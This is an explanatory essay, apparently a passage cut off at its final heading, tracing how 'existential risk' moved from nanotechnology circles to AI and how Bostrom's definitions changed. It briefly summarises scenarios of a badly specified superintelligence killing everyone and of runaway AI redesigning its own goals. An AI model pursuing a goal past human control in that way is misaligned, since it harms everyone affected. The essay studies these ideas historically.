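# How the term "existential risk" spread from nanotechnology circles to artificial intelligence, and how its meaning changed

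## What "existential risk" means, and how a term can be co-opted

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct, or will survive but permanently lose most of what it could have become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the phrase this technical sense in *Existential Risks* (2002), having presented it the year before in a talk to an institute for nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. People now use the phrase mainly about artificial intelligence, but they do not all mean the same thing by it, and critics have accused several groups of co-opting it. Judging that accusation requires knowing what the phrase first meant and what would count as co-opting it.

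Worry about human extinction is much older than the phrase "existential risk". Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a podcast's summary of the historian's work, distinguishes extinction from religious apocalypse. An apocalypse is a judgement, and usually leaves conscious life going on somewhere else. Extinction would most likely be an accident, and the universe would carry on without us. Moynihan dates the first serious thinking about extinction to the eighteenth century. Lord Byron later imagined people using steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that failing to prevent extinction would be the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view. H. G. Wells wrote an essay called "The Extinction of Man", and in 1973 the astronomer Ernst Öpik weighed the peace of one generation against thousands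 of later ones that might never live. Bostrom added a category that grouped extinction with certain disasters that people would survive.

### The grid and the 2002 definition

Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning how large a group is in danger, and by intensity, meaning how badly each member of it would fare. That gives six cells:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
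| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

"Terminal" is misleading here, because a terminal outcome can leave people alive but irreversibly crippled, without most of their chance of the kind of life they aspire to. Bostrom's examples include a life sentence in prison for a single person and permanent enslavement for a people. The last cell extends the idea to humankind as a whole, so he defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

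The most important word in that sentence is "permanently". Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from either. He called both extremely horrible, and added that they could be terminal for persecuted groups. "Potential" is harder to define. In 2002 it largely meant the potential to develop into "posthumanity", so a world where people lived on but never reached that stage would count as an existential disaster, however content they were.

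The grid leaves out a third dimension, probability, so a risk can be existential and very unlikely. It can even be existential when the actual chance is zero, because Bostrom meant probability as a well-informed person would judge it at the time. Some people feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first human-made existential risk.

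### The wordings of 2013 and 2020

Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, added two adjectives to the definition. Extinction now had to be "premature" to count, and the potential that humanity might permanently lose was now its potential for "desirable" development. "Premature" allows for the fact that physics makes extinction inevitable eventually. If humanity dies out at the heat death of the universe, having realised a good part of its potential, Bostrom calls that an existential success. "Desirable" makes explicit a value judgement that "potential" had implied, and the paper accepts that the concept is partly evaluative.

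Bostrom also changed the grid, adding future generations to the scale of scope and replacing "terminal" with "crushing". An existential risk became one with crushing effects on all, or almost all, future generations. He also changed the standard for success from posthumanity to "technological maturity", a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest attainable. By this standard, humanity fails if it dies out before reaching maturity, stagnates permanently short of it, reaches it in a dismally flawed way, or reaches it in good order but then ruins its prospects.

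In this paper, "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life of any species. If people evolved or re-engineered themselves into something else, that need not be a catastrophe, and permanently preventing such a change might be one.

The philosopher Toby Ord simplified the definition for general readers in *The Precipice* (2020), describing existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He dropped the separate mention of extinction, the words "premature" and "desirable", and the reference to technological maturity. Extinction becomes the most obvious of several ways to destroy that potential, alongside an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. New dark ages would be terrible but do not qualify. Ord says that the word "humanity" does not exclude the value of other animals, the environment or successors to *Homo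 sapiens*, although it seems to bring back the biological species. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for Convergence Analysis, quotes the passage in which he explains this.

Ord's version is easier to accept, since a reader can agree to it without any view about posthumans, but it depends almost entirely on the word "potential". Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, had already objected that no facts could settle what that word means. A transhumanist, who wants people to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, may think that humanity fulfils its potential by becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist may think it does so by going back to hunting and gathering. Torres also thought "permanent" too strong, since it would exclude a catastrophe that crippled civilisation for a billion years before it recovered. The first objection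 seems right, and it applies to both the 2013 wording and Ord's. It matters less in practice than one might expect, because most of the scenarios under discussion are ones that almost nobody would want.

### Neighbouring terms

**Extinction risk** is the risk that no humans survive. Many people use "existential risk" to mean this. Torres thought in 2015 that this was the more common usage, and quoted the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which defined an existential risk as a threat to the existence of the entire species. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) advised writers to say "extinction risk" wherever it fits, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon.

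The case for keeping a broader term is that some other disasters look about as bad as extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently leaves a few survivors at subsistence level, an oppressive regime in permanent control of the world, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can only ever support a much smaller population. Greaves has some sympathy with people who find "existential" an odd word for cases where nothing obviously ceases to exist, but keeps it for continuity. The working definition in *Existential risk* (Bloom, Pace and colleagues), on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, is similarly broad. Its two examples are human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism. Insiders shorten the term to "x-risk".

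Extinction risk is therefore narrower than existential risk, with one exception that Torres pointed out. If superintelligent minds descended from human technology killed every human and flourished across the galaxy, Earth-originating intelligent life would survive, and its potential might be intact. Under the 2002 definition, this would then not be an existential disaster. Torres considered this a fault in the definition, since Bostrom clearly does regard such a massacre as an existential risk. The exception matters little for asteroids, but it is close to the main scenario for AI.

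**Catastrophic risk** is a looser term. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković used "global catastrophic risk" for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Taken literally, that includes extinction. It is more useful to contrast existential risk with the risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover. Laws set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk.

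**Existential threat** is an older political phrase for a danger to the survival of anything, including a single state. In October 1993, shortly after Israel signed its agreement with the Palestine Liberation Organization, the Los Angeles Times article *Israel's Security Becomes a More Subtle Problem* quoted Shlomo Gazit, a former head of Israeli military intelligence: "Presently, I don't see any existential threat to Israel". The phrase can also cover more than physical destruction. Winter, Michael and Shiloa (2020) set out a definition by Michael under which Israel would also face an existential threat if it lost its Jewish majority or its international legitimacy. Dictionary.com's entry dates the phrase's spread to the 1960s–80s and its rapid growth to the 1990s and early 2000s. Its examples include Mark Zuckerberg's use of "existential" in 2019 for Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up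 Facebook.

### Two cases run through the definitions

A world dictatorship that lasted for ever and killed nobody would pose no extinction risk, but it would be an existential risk in the 2002 sense if it held people far below what they could have achieved. Bostrom's list includes a world government that stops technological progress and a repressive one that allows only a sliver of the good that a posthuman world could contain. In the 2013 terms, such a dictatorship would be permanent stagnation or a flawed realisation, depending on how far technology got, and for Ord it would be a failed world with no way back. If the regime used its power well and left humanity's prospects open, none of the three definitions would cover it, however undemocratic it was. In the political sense of the phrase, a world dictatorship would be an existential threat to every independent state.

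Cotton-Barratt and Ord showed a weakness in Bostrom's definition with the case of a regime that takes over the world but leaves its subjects a slight chance of escape. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition excludes the kind of event it was meant to cover. If it does count and people later escape, the "permanent" loss was not permanent. They proposed instead that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. If a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is one in ten, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 10, which is an existential catastrophe. Losing the last chance of escape would cut it from 10 to 0, which is a second one. A successful escape would instead raise it from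 10 to 100, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a "eucatastrophe".

The other case is a war that kills a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people at today's population, after which the survivors rebuild. It would be the deadliest event in history and an existential threat to many of the states that fought in it, but it would not be existential under the 2002, 2013 or 2020 definitions. Under those definitions, even a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt.

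Many people find that ranking perverse. The reasoning behind it comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought that most people see the bigger gap between the first two, but he saw it between the last two, because only the last war also prevents all the history that could have followed. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, that makes about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, is then worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Anyone who accepts the arithmetic has a reason to put existential risks ahead of nearly everything else, and the war would matter mostly for whether it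 made extinction or permanent collapse more likely. Many moral philosophers reject one of the premises, for instance that it is a loss when people who might have lived never come to exist. Either way, a danger's moral importance depends heavily on whether it counts as existential, which gives people a motive to want the label for the danger they care about.

### Adoption, drift and co-option

For any use of the term, a reader can ask who is using it, what it refers to, and what the speaker wants it to justify.

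In adoption, only the first answer changes. New people take up the phrase with its old meaning and for its old purpose. Drift is a change in the second answer, and it can happen without anyone intending it. The wording that Torres found on the Cambridge centre's website is a mild case. The centre was set up to study the same kind of danger, but a definition about the existence of the species excludes the everlasting dictatorship. Co-option depends on the third answer. Someone takes over a group's term for purposes that the group did not have or would reject, though the meaning may stay exactly the same. A lobbyist who used "existential risk" just as Bostrom defined it, to win a subsidy for a client, would be co-opting it.

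Merriam-Webster defines *co-opt* more broadly than this, covering both taking something over and absorbing people into a group, as when a system absorbs the students who struggle against it. A company could hire half a research community without changing its vocabulary. *The Inner Struggle* (2025), an article on social movements, argues that moral concepts and attributions of responsibility are inherent in how activists experience co-optation. Calling a change in meaning co-option, rather than drift, therefore accuses someone of causing it. It also implies that the new use came from the old one. Zuckerberg wasn't borrowing from Bostrom when he called a break-up plan existential, and a politician who calls AI an existential threat may likewise be drawing on the older phrase.

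The closest philosophical treatment is *Linguistic Hijacking* (Anderson 2020), which is mainly about the word "racist". In Anderson's model, a word's meaning depends on whose usage people defer to. As more people defer to those who call affirmative action racist, the meaning shifts, and the people who need the word to describe systematic oppression may eventually lose it. Anderson is concerned with dominant groups hijacking words that marginalised groups need. "Existential risk" came from an Oxford philosopher, so that moral criticism does not apply, but the mechanism might. Someone who learns the term from a newspaper or a chief executive will defer to that source about its meaning, and may never have heard of the 2002 paper.

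Anderson also grants that people will disagree about which uses are hijackings, because their judgment depends on what they already think of the thing the word refers to. The same problem arises with "existential risk". Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will tend to hear an executive's warning as adoption of the term, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will suspect co-option. Anderson denies that such disputes are merely subjective. For this term, what the speaker went on to ask for is at least one kind of evidence that people can consider without first settling the odds of extinction.

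## The 2001 talk to a nanotechnology institute

Bostrom, then at Yale, first presented his work on existential risks at a weekend gathering of the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, on 20–22 April 2001. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded the institute, a think tank, in 1986. According to MIT Technology Review, Drexler had predicted that within a few decades self-copying robots called assemblers would make any material that the laws of nature allow, one atom at a time. This proposal is usually called molecular nanotechnology. The founders thought that rapid change was inevitable and wanted people to discuss its technical and social consequences.

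The gathering was an annual meeting for supporters whom the institute called Senior Associates. Foresight Institute's *Senior Associates at Work and/or Play* (2002) advertised the next year's meeting as brainstorming and planning among 200 people with technical skill, money and "sheer pigheaded determination to make a difference". Their interests went beyond nanotechnology. The theme in 2000 had been "Confronting Singularity". Angelica (2002), in *Singularity is a major focus of Foresight SIGs*, described the Singularity as a dramatic transition in the next few decades in which machines achieve superintelligence. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) listed the risks of runaway AI among the topics. For that session, participants were to assume that human-level AI would probably arrive within 5 to 30 years and could then redesign itself and change its own goals.

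In 2001 Drexler opened the main programme with a talk on nanotechnology and how it combines with information technology. Bostrom spoke at one of the smaller special-interest meetings. His name isn't on the schedule (Foresight Institute, 2001), which lists only three such meetings: two late-night sessions of a group called SingularityWatch, and a Saturday evening session for the Singularity Institute, a small organisation working on AI. If Bostrom spoke at one of these, the first people to hear about existential risks at the nanotechnology institute were those most interested in superintelligence. This is only a guess, because the schedule may be incomplete.

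The rest of the talk's title was "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong", according to *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), a listing by the Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre that Bostrom later founded at Oxford. The title did not contain the phrase "existential risk". Bostrom's earliest dated uses of the phrase come from the month after the talk.

### From the talk to the journal

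In May 2001 Bostrom posted a longer version of the talk on the institute's news site. In the notice, Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wrote of "what I call 'existential risks'" and said he had given particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. He also asked whether the paper might become an institute white paper. Four of the institute's Senior Associates had already begun to plan a similar project on "transformational technologies", according to posts from early 2001 on the same page as Foresight Institute's *Boeing VP Dreams of Nanotechnology*. One of them had drawn a map of these technologies and their consequences, and asked readers what was missing.

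On 12 May Bostrom announced the paper on the mailing list of the Extropians, transhumanists associated with the Extropy Institute and its philosopher, Max More. They were optimistic about technology but also discussed its dangers. The Foresight Institute's news page for May 2001 carried a notice for its next conference, in San Jose, which was meant to make people think harder about "the more plausible perils of progress". The speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the economist Hal Varian.

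Bostrom's announcement included a joking spoiler warning for anyone going to Transvision, a transhumanist conference in Berlin where he planned to give the paper again. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025) notes that he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The paper came out in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which Oxford's repository marks as peer-reviewed. Bostrom's reference list includes a 1998 article at the same web address, but gives the journal's title as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Most people in these audiences probably already believed that humans might one day turn themselves into something better.

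Bostrom changed the abstract before publication. In the version he sent to the Extropians, he named two sources of danger, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. In the published version, he mentioned "well-known threats such as nuclear holocaust" before these. He also replaced a reference to ruining the potential of human civilisation with one to destroying the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. He gave no reason for either change. Mentioning nuclear war first would have made the category more familiar to outsiders, but it does not mean that he thought nuclear war the greater danger, since in the body of the published paper he called nuclear war and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to the existential risks of the twenty-first century.

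### The four classes

Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The names come partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang, and partly from the title of a book on general relativity.

A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be a bang.

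In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, Bostrom's word for a society of beings with much greater mental and physical abilities and much longer lives. The same nuclear war would be a crunch if it left some survivors who could never rebuild, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach. A crunch could also happen without a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, as in what Bostrom called "technological arrest", where the step to posthumanity turns out to be too difficult. He also listed "dysgenic" pressures, in which people with less intellectual talent would have more children and human intelligence would decline as a result. He thought this unlikely because IQ scores had been rising and natural genetic change was far too slow to matter before other developments overtook it.

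A shriek is a posthuman world that contains only a narrow range of what would have been possible and desirable. In Bostrom's first example, an upload, which is a human mind copied into a computer, makes itself more intelligent and uses that intelligence to improve itself further. It gets so far ahead of everyone else that it can arrange the world to suit itself.

In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses nearly everything of value. Bostrom's main example is evolution among digital minds, which could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection would be fast. Minds that spent some of their resources on play or other unproductive "hobbies" would lose ground to minds that spent everything on work and reproduction. A society could protect the minds with hobbies by taxing the others, but then it might lose out to societies that did not. Bostrom concluded that the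 only defence might be a single independent authority at the highest level, which he called a singleton. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

Shrieks and whimpers can therefore happen only after posthumans exist, and a crunch is by definition a failure to produce them. Only the bangs would make sense to a reader with no interest in posthumanity. Bostrom himself pointed out that, under this classification, a civilisation that gave up technology to be safe would be certain to suffer an existential disaster, because permanent failure to develop technology counts as one.

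Bostrom also considered the view that a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive. On that view, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone alive in 2001 would have died by then, unless medicine or freezing could preserve them. He did not endorse the view, and said it raised a deep problem about value that he would not try to settle.

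### The ranking of the bangs

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion, not as a firm claim.

| Rank | Bang | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Someone releases self-copying robots that eat or poison the biosphere |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | War brings on a nuclear winter or the collapse of civilisation |
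| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation | Our world is a computer simulation and its operators switch it off |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | An AI pursues a mistaken goal and kills everyone |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | A tyrant or terrorist makes a doomsday virus |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Self-copying robots escape and consume the living world as "grey goo" |
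| 7 | Something unforeseen | |
| 8 | Physics disasters | A particle accelerator destabilises the vacuum |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | A disease like AIDS spreads as easily as a cold |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | The object is probably at least 3 kilometres across |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | The Earth heats up as Venus may have done |

Bostrom put nanotechnology first because he thought a bacterium-sized robot that copies itself and feeds on organic matter would be much easier to design than a worldwide system for stopping such robots. The weapon would then exist for a time without a defence. Governments could not control it as they control nuclear weapons, because its makers would need no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous factories. Even if a defence came first, states might race to arm themselves, and each might see an advantage in striking before its rival. Bostrom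 took this last argument from a paper Mark Gubrud had given at a Foresight conference. The whole case depends on such robots being possible, which Bostrom accepted from Drexler and others in the field without arguing for it at any length.

Grey goo, the accidental version, came sixth because responsible engineers could make it very unlikely. They could avoid building self-copying robots altogether, make the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. Bostrom worried that people might not take these precautions under military pressure. He observed that nuclear technology can be peaceful in principle, yet states had built large arsenals and kept them on hair-trigger alert.

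The fourth entry contains the argument about AI that later became the most familiar. Programmers ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This requires only a badly specified goal and enough power to pursue it, not malice. For further analysis, Bostrom referred readers to work by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity Institute's website. He thought a conventional war between humans and robots of about human intelligence, as often depicted in the mass media, was extremely unlikely.

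AI has a larger part in the paper than its fourth place suggests, since the ranking covers only extinction. A flawed superintelligence appears again among the shrieks, along with a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its values on everyone. Bostrom thought shrieks had a substantial probability and crunches were much less likely than bangs. So AI already had a large place in the category of existential risk in 2002, though nanotechnology was the subject of the first entry and the most detailed policy proposal.

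### The probability estimate

In Bostrom's subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame for the disaster and did not calculate the figure. He wrote that one could, in principle, estimate the probability of each kind of failure and subtract the total from one to get the chance of success. But he ranked the risks without giving them numbers, and added some more general arguments.

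One of these starts from the fact that we see no sign of extraterrestrial life. If life often arose on planets like ours and spread through space, we should probably have noticed, so some step along the way must be extremely improbable. If that step lies ahead of us, perhaps because almost every civilisation destroys itself with its own technology, our prospects are poor. Bostrom left open whether it does, because several early steps in evolution, such as the origin of sexual reproduction, might have been improbable enough to explain the lack of signs. He concluded that the argument gave only subtle hints, but that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be very bad news.

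Bostrom also suspected that fiction biases people's judgement. Films often show heroes defeating an invasion but hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, since that would be dull to watch. People who get their sense of what is plausible from films may therefore underrate disasters that would make dull films. He admitted that the psychological research was ambiguous.

These are reasons to take the subject seriously, but none of them supports 25 per cent in particular. Bostrom also said that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the risk were about 1 per cent, so his conclusion did not depend on the higher figure. In a later text he repeated the 25 per cent figure alongside estimates by the philosopher John Leslie, who had put the risk of human extinction over the next five hundred years above 30 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had given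 present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. The three numbers are hard to compare, because they refer to different outcomes and Bostrom stated no period for his.

### What Bostrom wanted done

Bostrom asked first for more research and public awareness. He complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. He also wanted an international framework for sharing the costs of prevention. Reducing an existential risk benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, so he expected markets and individual countries to do too little.

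His most drastic recommendation was to use force, as a last resort, against countries that refused to regulate nanotechnology. He asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, that designs for destructive robots are already on the internet, and that other laboratories will soon catch up. Most countries agree to restrict and monitor the technology, but a few refuse. Bostrom said the others should first try to persuade them, then put pressure on them, and finally threaten or use force. He argued that a country that pressed ahead without adequate regulation in this situation would be committing an act of aggression, even if it had attacked nobody, and that preventing the destruction of humankind would override its sovereignty. He added that the intervention should go no further than necessary and that compensation for the country's people might be appropriate.

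Bostrom doubted that governments could permanently ban a profitable technology. He proposed instead that they try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that defences against destructive robots come before the robots, and vaccines before biological weapons. He called this differential technological development. By the same reasoning, he concluded that it would be good to have superintelligence early. A superintelligence could give advice on policy and would speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous gap between weapon and defence. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would help people to create uploads, and some might think uploading a better route to superintelligence than AI.

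In the first paper on existential risk, Bostrom argued, among other things, for speeding up superintelligence. A company accused of co-opting the term when it cites existential risk as a reason to build superintelligence soon can therefore point to a precedent in the paper that defined it. But Bostrom assumed that people would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence whatever they did, and much of the benefit he expected was protection against nanotechnology. Someone who rejects either assumption has less reason to hurry.

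Some of his other proposals were modest, such as more money for tracking asteroids, a public watchdog to review risky physics experiments, and better monitoring of epidemics. Before September 2001 he had also recommended more spending on counter-terrorism and civil defence. In a note to the published version, he wrote that American defence priorities had since moved in that direction and should move further.

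The paper ends with a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Bostrom distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will remain whatever anyone does, so the worst case of every action is extinction. Under maximin, everyone should therefore act as though the end were coming and, as he put it, start partying. He called maxipok a prima facie suggestion, since people have other moral aims too. But he also contrasted work on existential risk with "feel-good projects", and estimated that a million dollars would make a vast difference to research on existential risks and almost none to world peace.

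### The first readers

On 25 February 2002, a few days before the journal published Bostrom's paper, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute recommended it in an online discussion of how the world might end. An earlier contributor had suggested ecological collapse, biotechnology and epidemics, then added nanotechnology and runaway AI, and said he was unsure how to rank them. In his reply, *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end*, Atkins (2002) called the paper "one of the more definitive works in this area".

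Atkins was hardly an independent reader, because Bostrom thanks him in the paper for his comments. The acknowledgements also name Gubrud, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas and Amara Angelica, who wrote the item about the Singularity meetings. Bostrom had also discussed the paper with Bill Joy, whose 2000 article in *Wired* had drawn attention to some of the same dangers. The early approval therefore shows that people close to Bostrom had taken up the term. The encyclopedia entry *Extinction, Human* lists the paper together with articles by Freitas and Gubrud on nanotechnology, and gives a page on transhumanist.com as its address.

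### Whether Bostrom coined the phrase

Reference works usually credit Bostrom with coining the term in 2002. Bloom and colleagues write that he introduced it in the published paper. Wiktionary credits him with coining the "human extinction" sense that year, and separately lists a general sense, a risk to the existence of any entity. Bostrom did coin the technical sense, but he had done so by May 2001, when he wrote "what I call 'existential risks'". The earlier works on extinction that he cites include Leslie's 1996 book and a 2000 magazine article on twenty ways the world could end.

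It is less certain whether anyone had put the two words together before him. Theologians had come close. In *What Faith is Not*, a chapter of *Dynamics of Faith* (Religion Online), Paul Tillich called the certainty of faith "existential" because it involves a person's whole existence. He said that this certainty includes a risk, since the believer may surrender to something that is not really ultimate and may prove destructive. That is a risk to the meaning of one person's life, not to the survival of the species.

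Wiktionary's examples of the general sense, about Boeing and Tesla, date only from 2019 and 2020, and neither Wiktionary nor Bloom and colleagues give a use of the exact phrase from before 2001. This is weak evidence that there was none, because a dictionary's examples are not a full search. The Extropians' messages from the 1990s are an obvious place to look. Since both words were common and "existential threat" was already in use, it would be surprising if nobody had written "existential risk" before. It is safest to claim only that Bostrom gave the phrase its technical meaning, not that he was the first to use it.

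## How nanotechnology rejected its own doomsday scenario

Bostrom ranked nanotechnology first among the ways humanity might go extinct. By the time his paper came out in March 2002, many nanotechnology scientists were trying to rid their field of that idea. They thought it was bad chemistry and feared they would lose public support and funding because of it. Two years later Eric Drexler, who had first warned of the danger, also called its best-known version obsolete, though for a different reason.

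Drexler had raised the doomsday scenario in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that popularized the word "nanotechnology". The self-copying assemblers he imagined would bring great wealth, cure diseases and open up space. But an escaped replicator might outcompete living things. Drexler wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field came to call this grey goo, although the replicators need not be grey or gooey. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had described a worst case because he feared the public would be so taken with the benefits that it would ignore the risks.

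### Bill Joy's essay

The scenario reached a mass audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had spoken at the Foresight Institute's first conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He wrote that he changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. He reread Drexler's book, found some of its safeguards naive, and concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years.

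Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because nanomachines, engineered organisms and robots could all copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a single replicator could become many. Joy also thought, as Bostrom later did, that replicators would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because people might need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies.

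Drexler had proposed defending the biosphere with a kind of immune system made of nanomachines. Joy thought it might malfunction and attack the biosphere. He also doubted that humanity could escape the problem by moving into space. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", by which he meant no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that enforcement would be harder this time, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit and inspectors would have to intrude on their secrets and on people's privacy.

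Joy asked, "How high are the extinction risks?" He quoted Leslie's estimate of at least 30 per cent, and Kurzweil's view that humanity had a better than even chance of making it through. Then he pointed out that such figures left out "many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction". A year before Bostrom's talk, Joy was already concerned with a wider range of outcomes than extinction, but he had no name for this range and did not restrict it to permanent losses.

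Some readers took the essay seriously but disputed its picture of how technology develops. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) agreed that self-replication posed a profound challenge, but objected that prophets of technology tend to have tunnel vision. Someone who looks only at the machines will think the path of technology is unavoidable, because they overlook everything society does to steer it.

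Many researchers were less patient. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, told *Science* in November 2000 that "the research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe." Researchers had a good deal to lose, because that January, three months before Joy's essay, President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme that would be worth billions of dollars.

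### How scientists took over the word

The people Block called the lunatic fringe had supplied the name on the programme. Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced how this happened in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*. In 2006 they interviewed 16 people, including officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists. They compared these recollections with documents from the time: 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, 262 news and comment items from *Science*, transcripts of 12 congressional hearings, and 327 stories from American newspapers and business publications. They selected the newspaper and business stories by taking the first articles published around the 1st and 15th of each month, and all articles from years with fewer than 24. They recorded whom each story was about and tracked how definitions of nanotechnology changed from 1986 to 2005.

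The word "nanotechnology" had two definitions almost from the start. Drexler and the Foresight Institute used it to mean molecular machines that could build things, including each other, while scientists used it to mean work at a certain scale. In October 1987, Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for nanotechnology, which it defined as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, so this definition covered a great deal of existing physics and chemistry. American newspapers mostly used Drexler's definition, and many of their early articles on nanotechnology were reviews of science fiction novels.

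During the 1990s scientists found that the futurists' word "nanotechnology" could attract money. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that Congress was doubling the budget for biomedical research while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stayed flat. Nanotechnology was a way to get politicians excited about the physical sciences. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, told a congressional hearing in June 1999 that "a golden new era" was about to begin. In his written testimony he attacked the futurists' version of nanotechnology. A physicist in Granqvist and Laurila's study admitted that researchers who wanted the programme had done "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler".

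After 2000, public funding for nanotechnology in the United States grew tenfold in five years, and the scientists no longer needed the futurists. The Foresight Institute received none of the money, but its people kept some influence over the discussion of risks for a while. Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, the institute's co-founder, testified at a congressional hearing in April 2003, where long-term dangers were discussed more than the toxicity of new materials. These dangers included machine intelligence overtaking human intelligence and slipping out of control. In December 2003 the national programme held a large workshop on the social implications of nanotechnology, and no futurists took part. By 2005 the institute had adopted a new mission, "to ensure the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", and was playing down self-replication.

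Peterson had anticipated this in 1998, when she wrote in the newsletter that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding". The institute's supporters had already switched to "molecular nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing", and she expected that they would have to keep changing terms.

Granqvist and Laurila call this co-optation, and in most respects it fits the definition. Scientists took over a word that the futurists had made famous, used it to obtain money for other research, and then excluded the futurists. Drexler says that he introduced the term "nanotechnology" in his book, but the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974, which weakens the futurists' claim to it. The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about the order of events, because it comes largely from interviews held years afterwards, when people could explain their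 conduct with hindsight, and from a newsletter written by the losing side. The physicist's admission about hype still has some value as evidence because it reflects badly on the speaker's own community.

The public went on associating nanotechnology with tiny robots even after the futurists were excluded. Sociologists use "boundary work" for the ways in which scientists separate science from what they regard as non-science, and many earlier studies had assumed that it usually succeeds. One difficulty here was that scientists kept promising a revolution. *Bridging the Gaps* (López, 2004) compared Drexler's book with a volume edited by two promoters of the official programme and found that both used storytelling methods from science fiction to connect present abilities to future marvels. This made it hard for laypeople to see why the marvels were science and the disasters were not.

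### Smalley against Drexler

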